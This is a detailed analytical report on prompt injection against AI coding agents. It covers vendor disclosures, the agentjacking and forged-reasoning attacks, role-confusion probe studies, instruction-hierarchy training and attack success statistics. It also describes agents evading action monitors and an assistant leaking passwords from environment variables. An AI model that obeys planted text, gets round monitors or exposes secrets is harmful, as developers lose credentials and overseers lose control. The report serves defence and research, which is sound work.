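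Yet this consent probably covers much more than most users intend. The shop's developer would say that they trust their own project, including a stranger's contribution that they skimmed a week earlier, but they would not be agreeing to send that stranger the payment key. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that the trust prompt has "yes" already selected in most of the tools Adversa AI examined. Tenable notes that users may also approve later prompts quickly without understanding them. In its guidance on VS Code, GitHub warns that prompt injection can expose tokens and confidential files without the user's explicit consent.

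GitHub's reply to another company is harder to justify. In February 2026, PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* reported that text in a repository's README could make the agent download and run a malicious program without asking the user. GitHub confirmed the findings but closed the report the next day, calling them "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". But the product's documentation stated that, by default, the agent would need approval to contact any outside address, and PromptArmor had first confirmed that this protection worked for an ordinary request. The user in its test had not agreed to give up the approval prompt, so the software had failed to enforce a boundary that GitHub advertised.

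Vendors sometimes treat such failures as vulnerabilities. The attack that made GitHub Copilot turn off its own approval prompts has a CVE entry, as Willison notes in *The Summer of Johann*, and so does the Claude Code leak through name lookups. In both cases the vendor could correct a specific setting or rule. The same seems true of PromptArmor's finding, so principle does not fully explain the difference in treatment.

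### Bounties without warnings

The three companies affected by Comment and Control accepted the researchers' findings and paid them bug bounties. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Anthropic paid $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500. Anthropic classified the problem as critical, and GitHub called it a known architectural limitation.

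None of the companies requested a CVE number or published a security advisory. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Anthropic received a report in October 2025 and asked whether the method could also steal GitHub tokens. When the researcher, Aonan Guan, showed that it could, Anthropic raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. It paid the bounty in November and updated a security section of its documentation. GitHub first said that it knew of the issue and could not reproduce it, then paid in March 2026.

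The missing entries matter because security teams use scanners that check their software against catalogues of known flaws, and a scanner cannot flag a flaw that has no entry. Some projects also stay on one version of a tool so that an update cannot change their automated jobs unexpectedly. In an interview for *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Guan was certain that some users were still "pinned to a vulnerable version".

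An advisory could be useful even if prompt injection has no complete fix, because two of the vendors changed their products and users had a reason to want the newer versions. The Next Web notes, however, that the industry has no established way to disclose problems of this kind. Google added warnings to the instructions its agent receives, and Anthropic blocked one command. Guan told SecurityWeek that neither change dealt with the underlying problem. Google's agent kept the same tools, and the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different text, although Guan had not attempted a full bypass.

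Users therefore needed advice on configuration as well as on which version to install. The person who sets up an automated job decides which credentials it has and whether text from outsiders can trigger it, and can change both without waiting for the vendor. An advisory could have told maintainers to keep valuable credentials out of any job that reads outsiders' comments, which would have helped users of both old and new versions.

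## How injected text changes the agent's judgement

The stranger's paragraph in `docs/testing.md` changes how likely the model is to choose an action that the coding agent could already take, without giving the agent any new permission.

### Permitted actions and likely actions

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running the model usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. A tool call is made of tokens, so every possible tool call has a probability too. Let *A* again be the set of permitted actions, and let P(*a* | *c*) be the probability that the model proposes action *a* in context *c*. The planted paragraph changes the context from *c* to *c*′ but does not change *A*. It helps the stranger if P(*a* | *c*′) is higher than P(*a* | *c*) for some harmful action *a* in *A*.

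In the shop example, *a* could be a web request with the payment key in the address. The model would almost never propose that request without the injected paragraph, because nothing else in its context mentions the stranger's server. Once the paragraph is in context, the model might propose the request in one session in five, or in most sessions, and the harness would allow it every time.

A leak that takes several steps succeeds only if the model carries out every step. If the model opens `.env` in 80% of sessions and then sends the keys in 25% of those, the leak succeeds in 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% of sessions. This variation between sessions is one reason researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's action.

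### Three routes to a harmful choice

Injected text can raise the probability of a harmful action in at least three ways.

| Route | What the stranger could plant in the testing page | The model's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonated user | A request that reads as if the developer had typed it | It treats the stranger's request as the developer's |
| False fact | A claim that the tests need the project's settings to be on an outside server | It accepts a false statement about the task |
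| Forged reasoning | A passage that resembles the model's own working notes and concludes that the upload is fine | It treats the decision as one it has already made |

One passage can combine all three. The paragraph in the shop's testing page relies mainly on a false fact, that the upload is a normal part of preparing the tests. It doesn't have to imitate the developer, because the developer has already asked for a repair that involves running those tests.

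### False facts in an error record

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack called agentjacking, which plants false facts in error records. The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications. A website's code contains a public key that lets visitors' browsers send these reports, and anyone who copies the key can send them too. Developers can connect a coding agent to Sentry through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside tools.

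The attacker sends Sentry a fake error with a section that looks like Sentry's own advice on resolving it. Later, a developer asks their agent to fix the unresolved errors. The agent fetches the record, treats the advice as part of the diagnosis and runs the recommended command. That command starts the attacker's code with the developer's privileges, so the code can reach cloud keys and GitHub tokens. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* notes that every step in this chain is authorised.

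The agent can correctly identify the record as tool output and still make this mistake. The developer asked it to fix the errors, and genuine records contain information it needs to do that. The agent goes wrong by believing the record, and according to Tenet, it cannot verify whether a real crash produced the record.

*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an 85% success rate across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the attacker's code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data, perhaps because the advice seemed to come from Sentry. Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, says that more than 100 agents acted on its fake errors and that 2,388 organisations had exposed keys that an attacker could use. These accounts don't give the number of attempts behind the 85%, so the figure is better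 evidence that the method works than of how often it works.

Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June 2026. According to The Next Web, Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one specific piece of text. Sentry can't simply reject reports from strangers, because part of its service is collecting errors from their browsers.

False facts can also get past defences that look for instructions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested a screening step for the notes that AI assistants save in long-term memory. The screening reliably detected notes containing an attacker's instructions but did not remove false beliefs stored without instructions.

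### How a model can tell who wrote what

Impersonation and forged reasoning instead make the model mistake the source of the text. Before the context reaches the model, ordinary software wraps each part in role tags that mark it as the system prompt, a user message, tool output or the model's own text. Many models also have a role for their chain of thought, the working notes they write before they answer or act. The software tags the contents of `docs/testing.md` as tool output.

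These tags contain special tokens that a stranger can't produce by typing. If a web page includes the same characters, the software converts them into ordinary tokens. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that this makes the true source of a passage easy to find in principle. The model only has to look back to the last genuine marker and read the role next to it, which even a very small neural network could do.

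Training does not force a model to use this method. In ordinary conversations, short instructions usually come from users and long blocks of data from tools, so a model can nearly always identify the source correctly from the style of the text. The two methods give different answers only in unusual cases, such as when a web page contains text written like a user's request.

### Measuring the role a model perceives

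*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, used role probes to test which of these cues models rely on. As a model processes a token, it produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that it uses in later calculations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from a weighted sum of those numbers, and a role probe is a linear probe that predicts who wrote the text.

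A probe trained on real conversations could learn to recognise the style of each role instead of the effect of its tag. Ye and colleagues avoided this by wrapping each of 250 passages of web text in five different tags: system, user, chain of thought, assistant and tool. The words were identical under every tag, so the probe could only learn how the tag changed the hidden states. They call the probability the probe assigns to the user role "Userness". "CoTness" and "Toolness" are the same measure for the chain of thought and tool output.

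The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation in which gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, discussed growing tomatoes. They measured the model's own reasoning under three sets of tags.

| Tags on the conversation | Average CoTness of the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| Everything tagged as the user's text | 85% |

The reasoning scored only 2% for Userness even with the false user tags. The probe had been trained only on the effect of tags, yet its scores depended on the style of the text and barely changed when the tag was wrong. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in four models with 200 real conversations. Users' messages still averaged 76% to 88% for Userness and less than 20% for Toolness when they were tagged as tool output.

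Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. In their interpretation, the model represents "tagged as the user's text" and "sounds like the user's text" in much the same way, and style has a stronger effect than the tag when they conflict. Position can also outweigh the tag. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the context resembled a system prompt regardless of its tag, and a correctly tagged system prompt placed later did not resemble one.

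### Forged reasoning and a `.env` file

To test the effect on behaviour, Ye and colleagues gave an agent a shell and a folder containing a `.env` file, then asked it to summarise a web page. They prepared two versions of 100 Wikipedia pages. One version contained a standard hidden injection, a fake user command to upload the file. The other contained the same kind of hidden command, followed by a paragraph of forged reasoning that justified the upload.

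The tested models were all made by OpenAI. Standard injections succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on most of them and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. With forged reasoning, the success rate ranged from 56% to 70%. The agent had the same shell and the same file in both conditions, so the added paragraph of forged reasoning caused the increase. Another language model judged the results and counted any attempt to upload the file as a success, even if the upload failed.

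In one recorded session, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent first noted that it should not upload secrets, then accepted a forged justification and uploaded them.

Ye and colleagues tested the cause in a chat setting by attaching forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests. They then had another model rewrite each forged passage in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the style of a model's reasoning. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop in every model tested. On gpt-oss-20b, changing only the sentence structure reduced the rate to 26%, and replacing a single common phrase reduced it to 42%.

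The quality of the argument mattered much less. Absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. If the model had been weighing the text as a stranger's argument, it should have rejected the absurd justifications more often.

The probe measurements matched these results. On gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten passages. When the researchers sorted 626 attempts by CoTness, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

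They also ran 1,000 attempts without forged reasoning, again on gpt-oss-20b with a shell and a `.env` file. They placed the same command to upload the file in 212 different framings. Some stated who had supposedly written the command, and others imitated the formatting of a chat. The probe measured the command's Userness before the model produced any output. The success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

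Framings that named the user as the author might simply have been better attacks. To check this, Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which relates the probability of success *p* to Userness *U*, measured from 0 to 1:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −2.16 + 6.01*U* + *d*

Here *d* adjusts for the role that the framing claimed. Among framings that claimed the same role, a 10-percentage-point rise in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, so the probe was detecting more than whether the text named the user.

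### Whether role confusion causes the leak

Ye and colleagues conclude that prompt injection works through role confusion. Their rewriting experiment gives good evidence that style affects whether an injection succeeds, because success fell when they changed the style, but weaker evidence that style works by changing the role the model perceives. The rewritten passages might have failed for another reason, such as having fewer of the phrases that normally come before a model agrees to something. That could lower both CoTness and success without one causing the other.

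The 1,000 attempts have a similar limitation. Ye and colleagues varied only the text, and a framing that raises Userness may also make the command stand out from the rest of the page. The regression adjusts only for the claimed role. A more direct test would change the internal signal without changing the text, then check whether the agent's behaviour changed.

A probe can also find information that does not determine what the model does. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between system and user instructions. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts, although its hidden states contained a readable signal about how to resolve them. They found that a probe's accuracy alone did not determine whether changing the signal would change the model's behaviour.

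In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested an adapted role probe on two other models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They used AUROC to measure how well different signals distinguished attacks from harmless prompts. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Signal | Model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
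|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to system text | Qwen3.6 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Resemblance to system text | Gemma 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention moving away from the user's task | Qwen3.6 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Attention moving away from the user's task | Gemma 4 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The role signal was stronger for successful attacks in both models, which supports the link Ye and colleagues found. But a measure of attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier parts of its context, distinguished successful attacks from failed ones better than the role signal did. Role confusion may be one of several things that go wrong when an injection succeeds.

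Some failures don't seem to be mistakes about the source. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment in which Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, where a probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

### Which models the finding covers

Ye and colleagues used probes on four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters. The 1,000 attempts were all on gpt-oss-20b, the only model that standard injections often fooled in the earlier test. The researchers could not examine the hidden states of OpenAI's closed models, so their evidence for those models comes from behaviour. Forged reasoning also worked on three models from other companies, with success rates from 74% to 92%.

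Edelman and colleagues found that newer models differ in which false cues mislead them. They asked each model whether a passage in its context had come from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when only the content was misleading, but it was often wrong when the formatting was fake. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake formatting.

An attack that combined both cues was much more effective. In a set of simple tasks, such as reading an email and then updating a calendar, it succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time. The attacker's requests came from the same pool of harmless tasks as the user's, so these figures measure how well the attack impersonated the user rather than the models' willingness to do harm. In a more realistic test that included some openly malicious requests, Claude Opus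 5 carried out 29.7% of the requests hidden in tool output as fake user messages, about the same as the 28.6% it carried out when the user made the same requests directly.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested conflicting instructions in 14 open-weight models and also found differences between model families. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model followed the later instructions in most cases, while gpt-oss usually followed the policy. The rule that style outweighs the tag is therefore too simple to apply to all models. There is more support for the broader finding that models identify the source of a text partly from cues a stranger can forge.

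*When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that training teaches models to give more weight to text with a privileged tag. If a harness put a stranger's text in the system prompt by mistake, an attack would probably be more likely to succeed.

### Training models to rank instructions

Model companies try to reduce these mistakes by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which system messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. "Developer" here means whoever builds an application on the model. The shop's developer counts as a user.

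The hierarchy works like a series of filters. It starts with the set of all possible responses and applies each source's instructions in order of rank:

- If some of the remaining responses satisfy the new instructions, the model keeps only those.
- If none do, the model ignores the new instructions.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training favours the attempts that score well. Each task paired a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN, with a lower-ranked message written to make the model break it. A second model wrote these messages, tested them on the model in training and revised them. A short program checked whether the answer followed the rule.

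| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of attacks resisted, 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, share resisted | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test, share resisted | 88% | 91% |
| Success rate of human attackers | 36.2% | 11.7% |

The test with human attackers was the most demanding of these. The 127 participants could revise their attacks after each failure and earned a bonus for succeeding. They made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original, but still succeeded less often. Adding a second model to check the answers reduced their success rate to 7.1%.

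The training made the model slightly less popular in ordinary chat, where it won 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%. Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the tasks that looked forbidden but were harmless. That version resisted a few more attacks but refused many more harmless requests. When they trained an attacking model against a fixed copy of the improved model, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

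False facts can also help an injected instruction get past a hierarchy of this kind. The developer asked the agent to fix a failing test, and the stranger's paragraph presents the upload as part of that job. The agent can do both, so the instructions do not conflict and the hierarchy does not filter out the stranger's. If the developer had also told the agent never to send settings outside the project, the paragraph would conflict with a higher-ranked instruction and the model should ignore it.

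Under a stricter rule, an agent that never treated tool output as instructions would also ignore the genuine setup steps on the testing page, which the developer wants it to follow.

### Recognising sources or familiar attacks

A trained model might resist an injection because it recognises that the text came from a tool, or because the request resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly rely on recognising familiar attacks. This leaves the model exposed to new wording and can also make it treat legitimate requests as attacks. If it learned to treat all uploads as attacks, for example, the shop's developer might struggle to get it to upload a backup.

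The results from Guo and colleagues are evidence against the simplest version of this criticism, because their model improved on attacks and kinds of task it had not seen in training, including fake system messages. It had therefore learned more than a list of known phrases. But a model could do well on all of these tests by recognising general signs of manipulation, without using the tags to identify the source.

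Edelman and colleagues tested this distinction by training one version of Qwen3.5-27B against misleading content and another against fake formatting, then testing each on both types of impersonation. Each version resisted new examples of the type it was trained against. Training against fake formatting gave no protection against misleading content. Training against misleading content helped slightly with a few kinds of fake formatting, but not with imitations of the model's own format.

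Their experiment with a tiny model suggests why. At first, the model identified roles from the content of messages. After training against misleading content, it used formatting instead, which was also unreliable because the model could not distinguish genuine markers from fake ones.

Other defences have taught models crude shortcuts. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models two harmless questions in one prompt. On a test of general knowledge, the original Llama 3 refused the second question in 4% of cases. After training with a defence called StruQ, it refused the second question in 90% of cases. The model had apparently learned to refuse whatever came second, because attacks in such training data often appear late in the prompt.

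Even the language of an instruction can affect whether a model follows it. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages. The average gain was only 3 percentage points, but language has no bearing on which instruction has authority.

Training can make an injection much less likely to succeed, but the evidence does not show that models learn to identify sources reliably. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes changing the model's design so that the application can supply the origin of each text as a separate signal. The harness already has this information because it reads the files and receives the user's input itself.

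Edelman and colleagues use the same information to detect impersonation. They compare each passage's true source with the role that a probe infers from the model's hidden states, and raise an alarm if the probe classifies tool output as the user's text. The method separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly in their tests. It cannot detect an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone, so it could miss the paragraph in the shop's testing page. Correctly identifying that paragraph's source as a project document would not establish whether the paragraph was true.

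### Leaks without an attacker

Coding agents also expose secrets when nobody has tried to mislead them. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'I leaked secrets'* that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all the computer's environment variables instead, and leaked live passwords. In the shop, publishing a test log that contains the project's settings would be a similar mistake.

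An agent can therefore leak a secret even when its context contains no injected text, so a leak alone does not prove that the agent had an injected objective. An experiment can measure the effect of an injection by running the same task with and without it and comparing how often the secret leaks. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) show in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that detectors need the same kind of comparison. They paired attacked sessions with clean runs of the same task, and standard detectors raised a false alarm at the matching point in most of the clean runs.

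After a leak, the destination of the data can help identify the cause. If the shop's agent had sent the payment key to the address in the stranger's paragraph, that paragraph would be the obvious explanation, because the agent was unlikely to have found the address anywhere else. If the key had appeared in a public test log, the cause would be harder to identify, and the developer would need the full session record to see whether any text the agent had read told it to put the key there.

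## How often the attack works

Published attack success rates for coding agents range from 0% to about 85%, but both the agents and the tests differ. A rate depends on the task the agent receives, where the attacker's text appears, which actions count as a success, and whether the attacker can revise the text after a failure.

### What a success rate counts

To measure how often the attack works on the shop's project, a researcher could copy the project with the stranger's paragraph in `docs/testing.md`, ask the agent in 100 separate sessions to fix the failing test, and count the sessions in which it leaks the keys. The researcher would first have to decide what counts as a leak.

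| Event | How a researcher detects it | What can still prevent a loss |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes the upload | The tool call is in the model's output | The harness can refuse the call |
| The harness executes the upload | The command is in the session log | The command can fail, or a sandbox can block the connection |
| The keys arrive | The outside server has a copy | The developer can cancel the keys before anyone uses them |

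The chance that the keys arrive is the product of three probabilities:

P(arrival) = P(proposed) × P(executed | proposed) × P(arrived | executed)

Suppose the model proposes the upload in 20 of the 100 sessions, the harness executes half of those proposals, and every executed upload arrives. The stranger then gets the keys in 10 sessions, but a researcher who checked only the model's output would report a success rate of 20%. Published studies also measure success at different stages. Ye and colleagues counted uploads even when they failed, while Adversa AI's researchers received a file on their own server.

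The success rate also depends on whether researchers count attempts or scenarios. If a test has 10 scenarios with 100 attempts at each, and exactly one attempt succeeds in each scenario, the attack worked in 1% of attempts but in 100% of scenarios. The share of attempts is the better guide to what happens when an agent reads a planted page once. The share of scenarios matters more when an attacker can keep trying, such as by opening one issue after another.

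A test is also easier for the defence if the attacker can't change the text once the test begins. Real attackers can install the same product, see which texts fail and rewrite them. An attack is called adaptive if its author can revise it against the defence under test. Rewriting can make a very large difference, as it did in Ye and colleagues' experiment with forged reasoning.

### Cursor and GitHub Copilot in 2025

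In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot by planting instructions in coding rule files, which developers download to give an agent the conventions of a programming language or framework. They took rule files from a popular public collection and matched them with real projects from GitHub. They built 314 attack texts covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. Each text contained an instruction to run a harmful command, adapted from a library that security teams use to test their monitoring tools.

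In each trial, a program loaded a poisoned rule file, gave the agent an ordinary coding task and recorded the commands the agent ran. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack failed if the agent ignored the planted text or refused to run the command. The scoring allowed for variation because different commands can do the same thing. Success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. They were similar for projects in different programming languages.

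Parts of this design favoured the attacker. Liu and colleagues assumed that the developer had allowed the agent to run commands without approval, so the harness would execute nearly anything the model proposed. A planted instruction also looks more normal in a rule file, which exists to give the agent instructions, than on a page about testing. But they expect real attackers to use more sophisticated wording than they did.

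The 84% measures how often commands were executed, whether or not any data reached an outsider. Many of the commands had purposes other than data theft, such as creating a new user account. The result is also old, since the researchers tested Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot 1.102 with models that their makers have since replaced.

In their May 2026 follow-up, Liu and colleagues described how the agents behaved once an attack had worked, but did not measure new success rates. When planted text told one agent to find cloud credentials, the agent first searched the whole disk, found this inefficient and narrowed the search to the home directory. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know where a developer keeps credentials. Taking away the agent's terminal did not stop every attack, because the agent could write the harmful step into source code that the developer would later run.

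The follow-up also covers prevalence, meaning how much malicious text is in circulation. Of the skill files that Snyk confirmed as malicious in its scan of public registries, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware. Prevalence does not measure how often attacks succeed or how many agents encounter them. A registry can contain hundreds of malicious skills that hardly anyone installs, while one poisoned page in a popular project could reach thousands of agents. Estimating actual thefts would require both the number of times agents read such text and the rate at which they act on it, and Liu and colleagues do not estimate the first.

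### Rates in Anthropic's system cards

Companies often release a model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The attack success rates for coding in Anthropic's cards are more recent than those in the 2025 study, and far lower.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a graphical interface | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
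| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for the other two models from Digital Applied (2026), both reporting on Anthropic's cards. The Opus 4.6 rates shown were measured without additional safeguards. With safeguards, the rate for the graphical interface was still 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

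These rates do not form a simple trend. Attacks succeed more often in coding tests against Opus 4.8 than against the older Opus 4.6, but a stronger set of attacks could explain the rise even if the model had not become weaker. Models tested together are easier to compare. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic places Fable 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding safety tests, which suggests that the earlier Mythos Preview resisted these attacks better than Fable 5 does.

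An attack's success rate in coding tasks is a poor guide to its success rate in graphical interfaces, and vice versa. The same model resisted every coding attack, but when it worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded more than a sixth of the time. A coding agent that also operates a web browser is exposed to both kinds of attack.

The security company Gray Swan runs an injection test that isn't specific to coding. According to The Decoder, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and lower for the newer models, at 2.8% for Fable 5 and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5.

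### The auto mode test

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which no attack succeeded. Besides the classifier that reviews actions, auto mode has probes that scan the results of tool calls for injected instructions. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an irreversible action that could have harmed a real user, such as sending out sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for credentials.

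| Agent and model | Who reviewed actions | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 | 0.00% |
| Claude Code, average for the latest models | Nobody | About 2 of 2,160 | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Nobody | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

Anthropic gives percentages for the last three rows, and the counts follow from them if the average covers three Claude models with 720 attempts each. Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 also had no successful attacks in auto mode.

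About two attacks in 2,160 worked on the Claude models when nothing reviewed their actions, so nearly all of the resistance in this test came from the models rather than auto mode. For Codex, the reviewer cut the number of successful attacks by about 70%.

Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attacks were new to every model in the results, but nobody revised them after seeing how Opus 5 or auto mode responded, so this was not an adaptive test of either. The tuning probably did not disadvantage Codex, since attacks developed on a Claude model should, if anything, work better on other Claude models. The comparison is only a snapshot from July 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

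The test also differs from the shop developer's session. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser tools, and some tasks required working through screenshots. In the developer's session, the agent finds the stranger's paragraph in a project file that it opens during a repair. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model more than a complete product, because the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension.

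Willison said he would "love to believe" that Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude.

### Whether the harness stops a harmful command

Anthropic also measured the middle step, from proposal to execution, separately. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them that it was about security. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%).

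The testers stopped only 6 commands that auto mode would have allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands and let through 110, about one in ten. People also became less careful as a session went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have approved commands they would have questioned on their own laptops. But Anthropic's usage data suggest that approving commands is a real habit, since Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are presumably harmless, so this figure alone does not show how many dangerous commands users approve.

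In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode initially missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it missed 7%, although this figure includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic to guide the improvements.

A 7% miss rate applies to one proposal, but a model pursuing an injected objective can propose another action after a block. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. If each harmful proposal had an independent 7% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three would pass would be 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. In most Claude sessions, the model would not keep proposing harmful actions, because it usually looks for a safer approach after a block.

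Models sometimes work around a reviewer even without an attacker. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes EvasionBench, a September 2026 benchmark of 50 tasks that each require an operation the monitor forbids. Agents' success rate at getting round the monitor reached 88% when they had three attempts at a task. This suggests that multiplying a model's injection rate by a classifier's average miss rate does not give an exact attack success rate, because text that persuades the model to keep trying may also lead it to propose the actions the classifier is worst at recognising.

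### What zero successes can rule out

A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 720 attempts is (1 − *p*)^720. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

(1 − *p*)^720 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.42%

If the attack's true success rate were above 0.42%, more than 95% of such tests would have included at least one successful attack. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is therefore 0.42%.

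But the 720 attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If a model resists a particular planted text once, it will probably resist the same text again, so the other nine runs add less information than nine new scenarios would. In the extreme case, all ten runs of a scenario always have the same outcome and the test contains only 72 independent results:

(1 − *p*)^72 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 4.1%

The right limit for Opus 5 in auto mode is therefore between 0.42% and 4.1%, depending on how closely repeated runs agree. Writing several hundred new scenarios would lower the 4.1% limit a great deal, while running each existing scenario another hundred times would lower it only a little.

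Both limits apply only if future attacks resemble the 72 in the test, as they would if drawn at random from the same collection. But attackers can try hundreds of ideas on their own copy of the product and use only the one that works. A low average over a test set does not limit the success rate of that attack.

On 26 August 2026, Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), demonstrated an attack that was not among Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the attack ran code on the user's machine in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. Crosley reports three successes in five runs for the main version, and three in five and four in five for two forms of a variant. Three successes in five are consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. Even the bottom of that range is well above the limits calculated from Trajectory Labs' test, so this must be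 a kind of attack that the 72 scenarios did not represent.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating the attack as a vulnerability. According to Crosley, who relays Rehberger's account, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and does not guarantee security. In Anthropic's view, a classifier cannot be expected to catch a determined attack made up of individually harmless steps, and the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control over network connections. Anthropic has not addressed the finding publicly, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

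Rehberger considers this reply hard to reconcile with publicity about a 0.00% success rate. Crosley defends the reply as an honest account of what a classifier can do, but thinks Anthropic should not have marketed the number as a property of the product. Crosley's position is stronger. Rehberger's attack does not contradict the test result, but a developer who saw only the 0.00% figure could easily have concluded that auto mode made a sandbox unnecessary.

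### Repeated exposure

An exposure here means a session in which the agent reads text that an attacker planted. If each exposure independently has a chance *p* of leading to a successful attack, the chance of at least one success in *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance per exposure | After 10 exposures | After 100 exposures | After 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
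| 0.42% | 4% | 34% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 exposures. Most files an agent reads contain no attack, so a developer's agent may take years to encounter 100 attacks, or may never do so. An automated job that answers issues from the public could encounter that many in an afternoon if an attacker submitted them.

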